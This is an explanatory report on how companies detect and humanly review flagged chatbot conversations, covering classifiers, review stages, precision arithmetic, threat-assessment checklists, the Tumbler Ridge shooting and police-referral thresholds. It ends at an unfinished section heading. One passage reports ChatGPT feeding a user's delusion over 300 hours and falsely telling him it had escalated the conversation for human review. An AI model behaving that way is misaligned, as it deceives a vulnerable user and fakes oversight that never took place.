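# Human reviewers of flagged AI conversations: working conditions, psychological harm, agreement and bias

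## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reader

Companies that run AI chatbots use software to scan conversations for broken rules and signs that somebody may come to harm. When the software finds something, it flags the conversation or the whole account. Some flagged conversations go to a human reviewer, who reads them and decides what to do. The reviewer may dismiss the case, close the account, alert a parent, or hand the case to colleagues who can report the user to the police. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Meta AI) all have people who do some version of this work.

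The closest older job is content moderation on social media. Moderators mostly deal with posts that other people can see and report, but a chatbot conversation usually has only one person in it, so flagging depends heavily on software.

### Detection

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the company's process stage by stage, starting with classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and other monitoring systems.

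Anthropic defines a classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations. It builds its classifiers from Claude, either by giving the model written instructions or by training it further for the task. The company can run several at once, each to detect one type of harm (Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, 2026). A reasoning model is a language model that works through a question in steps before it answers. This takes longer but should help distinguish, for example, a crime novel from a real plan that shares most of its vocabulary. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items, such as words or web links.

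Hash matching, by contrast, computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with the fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. It works well for material already catalogued. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them and a classifier for uncatalogued images produced another 2,018, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Typed threats have no stored fingerprints to match, so detecting violence in text depends mainly on classifiers and reasoning models, which can only estimate whether a message is violent.

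They also have to base their estimates on more than one message. OpenAI points out that a message that looks harmless alone can look worrying as part of a pattern, within a long conversation or across several. A company has to keep conversations for a while to find such patterns. Anthropic gave this reason in June 2026 when it began to hold prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, even for business customers whose data it had previously not stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. By November the company was offering some of those customers a temporary return to zero retention, under terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models* that keep the real-time classifiers running. However, a human reviewer cannot read a flagged conversation afterwards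 if the company has not stored it.

A flag does not always lead to a human reader. When Anthropic's software detects possible suicidal thoughts in a consumer conversation, it shows the user a banner with crisis helplines. The banner does not affect the account, and Anthropic does not send the conversation to the helplines, according to its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. Anthropic has a separate internal procedure for assessing how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is when a concern reaches it by another route, such as a report from a user or a third party.

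The banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude, but users can easily suppose that the chatbot itself decides when to call for help. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found a bad case of this confusion in 2025 when he studied the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. Over 300 hours and more than a million words, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. When Brooks began to see through the delusion, the chatbot told him that it was going to escalate the conversation to OpenAI, and later that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident," though it could do neither. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Adler found the messages so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained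 the ability since he left, and the company confirmed that it had not.

Brooks himself also wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and quoting from the conversations. According to Adler, they sent mostly generic replies, some about personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the safety team. OpenAI answered that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the responses to people in distress. That answer addresses the chatbot's behaviour but not whether a user's direct complaint now reaches a reviewer. Anyone running such an operation would want to test this by submitting a complaint.

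### The first reading

At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation by looking at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI says it involves people because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

The reviewer has to decide both whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. Someone can break the rules with an obscene joke without endangering anyone, while a person at real risk of hurting others may write nothing that clearly violates a policy. The case can then go to enforcement, be escalated for a more detailed review, or end there if the reviewer dismisses it or gives it low priority.

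The summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, which seems to imply that a person looks at every flag. When nobody can finish the queue, giving a flag low priority may amount to dismissing it.

Anthropic's staff cannot read consumer conversations by default. Anthropic makes exceptions when a user consents while giving feedback and when it needs to enforce its usage policy, in which case only designated members of its Trust & Safety team have access. For its most capable models, it promises the business customers mentioned above that only a small set of approved reviewers will have access and that a log, which reviewers cannot alter, will record every access. Some of these customers can receive the log. Within two business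 days of an employee viewing a message, they get an entry giving the reason, either a safety review or an incident investigation. Automated scanning produces no entry. The service, described in Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, does not cover people on consumer plans, who have no comparable way to learn that somebody has read their conversation.

### Investigation, action and appeal

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more time, expertise or authority. OpenAI escalates a limited subset of cases, those that show signs of potentially serious real-world harm. Investigators then assess the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's earlier account, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), describes no separate investigation stage. Instead, one small team read the conversations of users who seemed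 to be planning to harm others and could ban accounts.

A ban is the most common serious outcome. OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the person from opening new ones.

Alerts to parents work differently, since the worry is usually that a teenager will hurt themselves. OpenAI may notify a parent who has linked accounts with their child when its system and its reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The parent gets only the information needed to keep the teenager safe and cannot read the conversations. Meta began a similar service in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. A person reads every flagged chat before an alert goes out, and Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that some parents will get an alert without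 real cause. Meta has therefore told its reviewers to prefer a false alarm to a missed case, which is more guidance than most published accounts of this work contain. The company describes the human check as applying while it improves its detection, which suggests that the check may not be permanent.

A company makes a referral when it reports a user to the police on its own initiative, rather than in response to a court order. OpenAI does this when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In May 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida wrote to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym, and shooting her and then himself if she refused to take him back. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026; roughly, "The first person arrested because an AI called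 the police"), which draws on the *Palm Beach Post*, OpenAI's software flagged the conversations and passed them to human reviewers, and the company reported them to the FBI. The FBI gave the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the chats with text messages the man had sent to the woman. He later pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

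The detectives could check the chats against the text messages, but OpenAI's reviewers presumably had no outside evidence to use. In a Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the man's lawyer denies he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, the investigators saw less of the conversation than a reviewer following OpenAI's instructions would have read.

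Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two cases from press reports. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a review team read them because of their severity, and deputies arrested her at home. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who decides, how fast, or against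 what threshold, not for contacting the police. The delay in the first case makes the question of speed a fair one.

Self-harm cases have mostly not gone through this channel. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring them to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Meta, by contrast, is building the means to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide.

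In the last stage, users can appeal. OpenAI accepts and reviews appeals against its enforcement decisions. Anthropic reports that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one in ten of those appealed. The bans cover every breach of its terms, including use from countries it does not serve, so readers can infer little from these figures about dangerous conversations in particular. At some 63,000 bans a day, it is difficult to see how people could have read the conversations behind each one, and for many banned users the appeal may be the first time anyone looks. An appeal can restore an account, but it cannot take back a report that the police have already acted on.

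### Other people who read the conversations

The term "human review" covers three jobs: reading live cases for danger, rating conversations to improve a model, and labelling text to train a filter. People who do the last two often work for a vendor, an outside firm that supplies staff to AI companies.

Raters see a sample of ordinary chats, most of them unflagged. At Google, they judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Contract workers did similar work for Meta through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier. They told *Business Insider* that they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on comparable ones elsewhere (Smith, 2025). Even when raters see such details, they are judging the chatbot's answers, and their ratings affect a later version of the model.

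A labeller reads a piece of text and records a label for it, such as "threat" or "no threat". A classifier learns what to flag from thousands of these labels. Some of the text comes from real users. In *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai* (2025), Anthropic reserved the right to train its safety classifiers on conversations flagged for review. A wrong label may lead to more flags for other people later, though it does not affect the person who wrote the text.

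Only the person who reads live cases for danger can directly affect a particular user, by closing the account or prompting a call to a parent or the police. Companies do not always distinguish between these jobs when they describe them to users. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying FAQ cover rating and safety review in the same passage, and Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years in either case. If a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, reviewers can't read future chats to improve Google's services, but they may still read them to protect Google, its users and the public.

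Because of this overlap, a rater will sooner or later find a real threat in a chat that no classifier flagged, and will need somewhere to report it. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before a vendor receives them. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means the vendor's rater cannot tell who made the threat unless the text identifies them.

### Why most flagged conversations are harmless

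Reviewers of flagged conversations spend most of the day reading harmless ones. Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a good classifier flags more harmless conversations than dangerous ones.

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are dangerous. A false positive is a harmless conversation that the classifier or reviewer treats as dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous one treated as harmless. Precision is the share of marked conversations that are dangerous. Recall is the share of dangerous conversations that are marked.

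Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations and 100 of them are dangerous, a base rate of one in 100,000. The classifier catches 90 of the 100, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 10,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 10,090 flagged conversations, of which 90 are dangerous, so the classifier's precision is about 0.9%.

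Suppose that a reviewer recognises 90% of the dangerous cases and correctly clears 95% of the harmless ones. Of the 90 dangerous conversations, 81 go forward, along with about 500 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Precision rises from about 1% to 14%, but six out of seven people whose cases go forward have still done nothing dangerous. If the company called the police at this point, most of its calls would be mistakes.

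An investigation stage helps with this. If an investigator reads all 581 remaining cases with the same success rates as the first reviewer, about 73 dangerous and 25 harmless ones are left.

| Invented example | Dangerous cases remaining | Harmless cases remaining | Precision | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% | 100% |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
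| After the first reviewer | 81 | about 500 | 14% | 81% |
| After an investigator | 73 | 25 | 74% | 73% |

Every stage that removes false positives also misses some of the dangerous cases. Together the stages miss 27 of the 100, including ten that no reviewer sees because the classifier doesn't flag them.

Precision depends as much on the base rate as on the quality of the classifier. If the 10 million conversations included 1,000 dangerous ones instead of 100, the same classifier would have a precision of about 8%. Outsiders cannot calculate precision for ChatGPT from OpenAI's announcement on referrals because, as Rijo points out, the company did not say how many conversations the referrals came from. Simple accuracy is no substitute, because a reviewer in the invented example who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99% of the time but miss every dangerous case in the queue.

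The figures in the last row of the table are also too optimistic, because they assume that the investigator's mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. The 500 harmless conversations that the first reviewer passed on are likely to be the ones that look most like threats, so an investigator who reads the same words will mistake many of them for threats too.

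## Deciding whether a conversation is a threat

A reviewer who opens a violent conversation has to judge whether the user means to hurt someone (intent), whom (target), with what (means), when (timing), and how far to believe any of it (credibility). The conversation is usually the only evidence.

A reviewer can infer almost nothing about intent from a message like "On Friday I'm taking my uncle's rifle to the office," even though it includes a weapon, a place and a day. The user could be planning to do it, or could be an employee angry after a bad meeting, a novelist writing dialogue, someone role-playing, or a researcher testing how the chatbot responds.

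Reviewers can use the rest of the conversation to judge whether a violent passage is fiction or a threat. A novelist usually has characters and earlier scenes, and cares how the passage reads. Real names and addresses are more worrying, as are practical questions that continue after the story has stopped. These signs can mislead, because novelists also ask practical questions for research and a person planning violence can call it fiction. OpenAI counts conversations whose legitimacy is unclear among its hardest cases. Reviewers can also mistake an exaggeration that is common in another country for a plan.

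Threats are also harder to judge because the chatbot writes half of the transcript. If a user asks for a revenge story and the chatbot adds a rifle to the plot, the rifle is weak evidence about the user's intentions. Reviewers should note whether the user or the chatbot introduced each detail.

### How threat assessors work

Police forces, large employers and universities use threat assessors, specialists who judge whether a person is moving towards violence. They distinguish between making a threat and posing one. In the 1990s, researchers at the US Secret Service studied 83 people who had attacked or nearly attacked public figures, and found that few had directly threatened the target beforehand. Most people who make threats never act on them. Assessors therefore pay more attention to what a person is doing than to how alarming their words sound.

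Threat assessors usually use structured professional judgement, a method that lies between intuition and a scoring formula. They gather information from several sources and work through a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence. They then explain how the factors fit together in the person's life, what could make violence more or less likely, and what to do about it. One factor, such as a rehearsal of the attack, can outweigh the rest, so assessors do not simply add up points.

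Two of the best-known lists are the WAVR-21 and the TRAP-18. The WAVR-21 (Workplace Assessment of Violence Risk) is for workplaces and campuses. Its 21 items cover motives, violent preoccupations, access to weapons and preparation, and things that hold a person back from violence, such as family ties. The TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol) is for people who may commit ideological violence alone. Ten of its items describe longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a thwarted career. The other eight are warning behaviours, which are changes that suggest a person is getting closer to an attack. An assessor who finds even one warning behaviour should start actively managing the case. Trained assessors do not always agree on the items.

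| Warning behaviour | Meaning | What a chat reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Questions and stated plans, but not purchases or visits |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause, as work or relationships suffer | Repeated returns to the subject; the user's own account of the damage |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or as the heir of earlier attackers | Admiration for attackers, if the user expresses it |
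| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, apparently to test oneself | Little, unless the user describes it |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target | A rise in messages on one account |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to do harm | Possibly the chat itself |
| Last resort | A belief that only violence is left | Desperate or final language |
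| Direct threat | A threat sent to the target or the police | Only what the user reports having sent |

Leakage is an awkward fit. A user who treats the chatbot as a diary may not think of it as telling anyone.

A threat assessor can interview the person and talk to relatives, teachers or colleagues. They can often get police, court or employment records, check whether the person owns a gun, and return to the case a month later. A chat reviewer can normally do none of this, but may have hundreds of pages that the person wrote in private over several months, which few assessors get.

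A reviewer can still use these lists if they mark an item as unknown when the chat contains no evidence about it. A user who never mentions a gun may still own one. If a rule requires a stated target, weapon and date before a referral, reviewers have to treat anything the user left out as nonexistent.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

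OpenAI confirms the outline of what happened before the attack. In June 2025 its abuse detection identified the shooter's account for "furtherance of violent activities," according to The Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account that OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

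The account of an internal debate comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) draws on the same report but says the dozen employees themselves decided not to contact the police.

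According to one complaint, reported by Michigan Public (2026), the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and the safety team urged management to notify the authorities. In September thirty more people who had been at the school sued, and added the allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators with the approval of chief executive Sam Altman. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief," meaning that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part. His statement,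 quoted at length in Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

After Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, the minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, said they were disappointed to see no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags violence. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under its current criteria. In April, Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology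 necessary but "grossly insufficient."

In March, the parents of a girl critically injured in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting filed the first suit against OpenAI over the attack (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). By November there were 41 suits, including claims by the province and the school district. Eby blamed the September suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The families replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California.

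In November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that obliges psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He says that ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That is plainly true, but the families also make the simpler argument that two employees read the conversations and believed the danger was real. Most product makers never have such knowledge. If a court accepts that reading conversations creates a duty, however, companies may find it legally safer to have people read fewer of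 them.

Outsiders may soon be able to judge the June decision for themselves. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the shooter's chat logs released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also describes an earlier *Mother Jones* report, based on unnamed sources, that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer. A home-made device would be strong evidence that she had the means to carry out an attack. But if the exchange took place on her second account, no reviewer at OpenAI saw it before the attack. Internal records may take longer to emerge, because OpenAI is also contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy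 order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

Some of the other warning signs were on Roblox, another company's gaming platform, where the shooter had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall. A threat assessor who searched her online activity might have found the simulation and connected it with the chats, but OpenAI's reviewers presumably had no way to do so. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar conversations they debated that year without an attack following, so it's easy to judge them too harshly in hindsight.

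### How OpenAI changed its test

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI wrote that it might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others." A spokeswoman later said the account banned in June had not met the threshold for referral, which she described as a "credible and imminent risk" of such harm.

By February 2026 OpenAI had loosened the criteria. O'Leary explained that there may be a risk of imminent violence even if a user does not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. OpenAI repeated this almost word for word in its public account in April. It also said that it notifies the police when the criteria are met, whereas in the 2025 version it had said only that it might.

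OpenAI kept the word "imminent" but changed the evidence that reviewers need before they can call a risk imminent. The new test treats missing details as unknown, which is closer to how a threat assessor works. In the case that made the word famous, the attack came eight months after the account was flagged. Few people would call that imminent, yet OpenAI says it would now refer the account. Reviewers need a written explanation of the word, preferably with worked examples.

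According to O'Leary, OpenAI began work on the new criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, which may mean before the attack. She does not mention any new review of accounts the company had banned under the old criteria. A company that loosens its referral criteria should apply the new ones to recent cases that narrowly failed the old ones, starting with those on which reviewers disagreed.

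### Why self-harm goes to someone else

When users are a danger only to themselves, OpenAI has preferred to involve someone they know. The parental alerts began in autumn 2025, too late for the June decision. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an equivalent for adults. A user nominates a friend or relative, who must accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message with no details from the chat.

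OpenAI said it kept self-harm cases from the police to protect users' privacy. Consent is another good reason to treat these cases differently from threats to others. A suicidal user can agree in advance to an alert meant to help them. The potential victim of an attack doesn't get that choice, and the user can't consent for them. Warning a relative about violence isn't always safe either, since the first victims in Tumbler Ridge were the shooter's own family. Many people threaten both themselves and others in the same conversation, so reviewers need a rule for those cases. The simplest is to assess the danger to others first, then also send the self-harm alert if the user has set one up.

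### Anthropic's two referrals

Both people Anthropic reported to the police in 2026 had named a target and claimed to have a gun. In the August case, the company told San Francisco officers that a man intended to kill its employees. A spokesperson told a local newspaper, "This is our safeguards process working as intended," according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. In the Florida case, Anthropic judged that a woman's plan to attack a sheriff's office was credible, and prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a second-degree felony (Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

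The two cases don't establish that Anthropic has a lower threshold than OpenAI had in June 2025, because a fairly strict test would have caught both. They also don't show that the reviewers were right about the danger. Even the felony charge concerns what the woman wrote, which is easier to prove than what she meant to do.

The reviewers in the San Francisco case also had a conflict of interest, because they were judging a threat against their own chief executive and colleagues. They may have been quicker to believe it than a threat against strangers, although the delay over the weekend suggests otherwise.

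### Objections to calling the police

Privacy is the most common objection. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, critics pointed out that Sam Altman had recently called for chats to have the kind of privacy people get from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender quoted in Futurism, worried that a system that reports what users type would threaten the confidentiality of defence lawyers' clients, because those lawyers often write about crimes.

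Therapists also break confidentiality to prevent serious violence, and patients still see them, but a therapist has met the patient and normally explains this limit at the first session. Wilkins notes that the Florida woman who treated Claude as a diary was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her conversations. A company that reports users to the police should say so where users will see it, not only in its policies.

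The law seems to leave room for referrals. When a government asks for user data without legal process, OpenAI will disclose it only if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The federal Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' messages, but the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

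A second objection is that the police may make things worse. Officers who expect a gunman arrive prepared to face one, and a person in a psychotic or suicidal crisis may not respond to shouted orders. The company can reduce the danger by telling the police what it does not know, including whether there is a gun, and by sending enough of the conversation to show the user's state of mind. It can also ask for a mental health team where one exists, but it cannot control who responds. A referral does not have to lead to an immediate visit. In the case of the Florida financial analyst, detectives checked the chats against other evidence before they arrested him.

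Angry users may also stop confiding in a chatbot, or move to one that nobody monitors, if they learn that a stranger could read their worst thoughts and call the police. Reviewers would then miss the warning, and the chatbot would have no chance to calm the person down. There is little evidence on how often this happens, but it seems likely to depend on how many false referrals people hear about. That is more a reason to reduce false referrals than to stop calling the police altogether.

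### How likely is likely enough

A company that refers some users and not others has a threshold, even if it is unwritten. Decision theory offers a simple way to set one. Let *p* be the probability that the user will attack someone, C_FP the harm from referring a harmless user (a false positive), and C_FN the harm from missing an attack (a false negative).

If the company refers the user, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Referral is the better choice when the second is larger than the first, which works out as

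*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed attack is 50 times worse than a false referral, the threshold for referring a conversation is a 1 in 51 chance of an attack, or about 2%. A company that waits until an attack is more likely than not treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

A 2% threshold is lower than most people expect. In the invented example of 10 million conversations, the first reviewer forwarded 581 cases, of which 81 (14%) were dangerous. That is far above the threshold, so if the reviewer could not tell the dangerous cases from the harmless ones, the company should refer all 581, including the 500 harmless people. A company that refuses is acting as if a missed attack were at most about six times as bad as a false referral.

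Most companies would want an investigator to look first. In the example, that cut false referrals from 500 to 25 but missed eight dangerous users whom referring everybody would have caught. If a false referral counts as one unit of harm and a missed attack as 50, investigating first does slightly less harm than referring everybody, 425 units against 500. Referring everybody becomes the better choice once a missed attack is more than about 60 times worse than a false referral, so the decision depends heavily on a ratio that nobody can measure.

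The rule also assumes that a referral prevents the attack. If the police could stop only a quarter of the attacks they heard about, each correct referral would have a quarter of the benefit, and the threshold would rise from 2% to about 7%. Nobody knows whether a call to the RCMP in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting the following February.

The rule also leaves out the options between making a referral and doing nothing. A company can ban the user, keep the account open and monitor it closely, or ask for a second opinion. A ban can make things worse, because the company may lose sight of a user who is still dangerous. The rule also treats each case separately, so it misses harms that build up across cases, such as lost trust and the strain on police.

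The formula's largest gap is *p*, because no reviewer can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk by reading a chat. The formula is still useful for writing criteria, since a company using it has to state how much worse one mistake is than the other. It also helps when reviewers disagree. If several trained people read a conversation and some of them believe the threat is credible, it is hard to be confident that the risk is below 2%.

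### Who should decide

The people who judge cases should not also set the threshold. How many false alarms a society should accept to prevent one attack is a question of values, and reviewers have no special authority over it. Senior management or lawmakers can decide it in advance. Eby wants a national threshold for reporting in Canada. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects that only the companies that profit from the technology examine its safety systems, and wants an independent authority to oversee those systems.

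The people who have read a conversation should decide whether it meets the threshold. At OpenAI the investigators and the legal department both report to Kwon, who says they define and apply the standards. It is reasonable to argue that managers should have the last word because they can keep decisions consistent, know the legal risks, and can be held responsible. But they have usually read less of the conversation and have more reason to think about headlines. After 41 lawsuits, that pressure probably leads them to make too many referrals, since victims' families sue and people wrongly reported seldom do.

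A sensible arrangement would let a trained investigator refer a case at any hour if one colleague agrees, without asking an executive. A manager who wanted to block the referral would have to give written reasons, and nobody responsible for public relations would take part. When the threat is against the company's own staff, an outside assessor should give the second opinion. Sharing the decision also spares the investigator from having sole responsibility for it. Kwon says his staff know they may have to make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives."

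## Staffing the review: employees, contractors and workload

OpenAI employees debated the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. A company could also give such cases to a vendor's staff, or to freelancers who pick up tasks on an online platform.

### Employees, vendor staff and freelancers

Employees are usually the most expensive reviewers, but the company controls their computers, their training and what they can access. An employee who doubts a rule can also often ask the person who wrote it.

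A vendor hires the reviewers and charges the AI company by the hour or by the item. It can recruit where wages are low and find people who read languages that none of the AI company's own staff can. It can also add fifty people fairly quickly if looser referral criteria double the queue. This flexibility makes the vendor's staff less secure in their jobs, because the AI company can shrink the contract as easily as it expanded it. Freelancers have even less security. They often work at home on their own computers, and they earn nothing when the platform runs out of tasks.

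Every outside firm adds people who could leak a conversation, and nobody can see whether a freelancer at home is photographing the screen. A company can reduce the risk by removing names and places before it sends conversations out for rating. This works less well when reviewers are assessing danger, because a threat against a named person at a specific address is more worrying than one against "my boss". These reviewers need to see such details, which is a good reason to keep them in-house.

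The staffing arrangement also affects how easily reviewers can get a bad rule corrected. Suppose the rubric requires a named target, so reviewers repeatedly have to dismiss conversations in which men write about killing "her". An employee can show the policy writer three of these cases the same afternoon. A vendor's reviewer tells a team leader, who tells an account manager, who decides whether to raise it with the client. If the vendor measures accuracy as agreement with the rubric, a reviewer who follows the bad rule is scored as fully accurate. A freelancer paid by the task loses money by stopping to report the problem. A company that outsources can fix some of these problems by letting reviewers send questions directly to the policy writer, paying them for that time, and sharing the answers with all reviewers.

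### Who reads the conversations now

OpenAI and Anthropic have in-house teams that read users' conversations for signs of danger. Sarah, who appears in the Pulitzer Center investigation of OpenAI's team, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. The investigation suggests that the team is tiny. If so, the dozen or so employees who debated the Tumbler Ridge account must have either made up a large part of it or included people from other departments.

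Many more people read ChatGPT conversations to improve its answers. OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors for this, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user wants, and rates and criticises several answers from ChatGPT. The dashboard leaves out usernames, and OpenAI first filters the text for personal information, though it admits the filter can miss some. Some tasks include a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which occasionally mentions where the person may live.

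The contractors reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. One called the work "very rote" and said the instructions constantly change and often contradict one another, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's review of threats and self-harm, but one guide tells its contractors to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" or personal information. If both kinds go into the same queue, a threat could wait behind many tasks escalated only because they contain a phone number. OpenAI would do better to give contractors a separate button for threats and route those cases faster.

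Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. The raters who work on Meta's and Google's chatbots have similar jobs, which can disappear quickly. In 2025 GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Working directly for an AI company does not guarantee a secure job either. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, dismissed about 500 annotators from its large in-house team that September.

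These raters do not decide whether to call the police about a user. A vendor that makes no referral decisions could still influence them, because a case its staff dismiss at the first reading never reaches an investigator. Companies should say which stages of danger review, if any, they outsource.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

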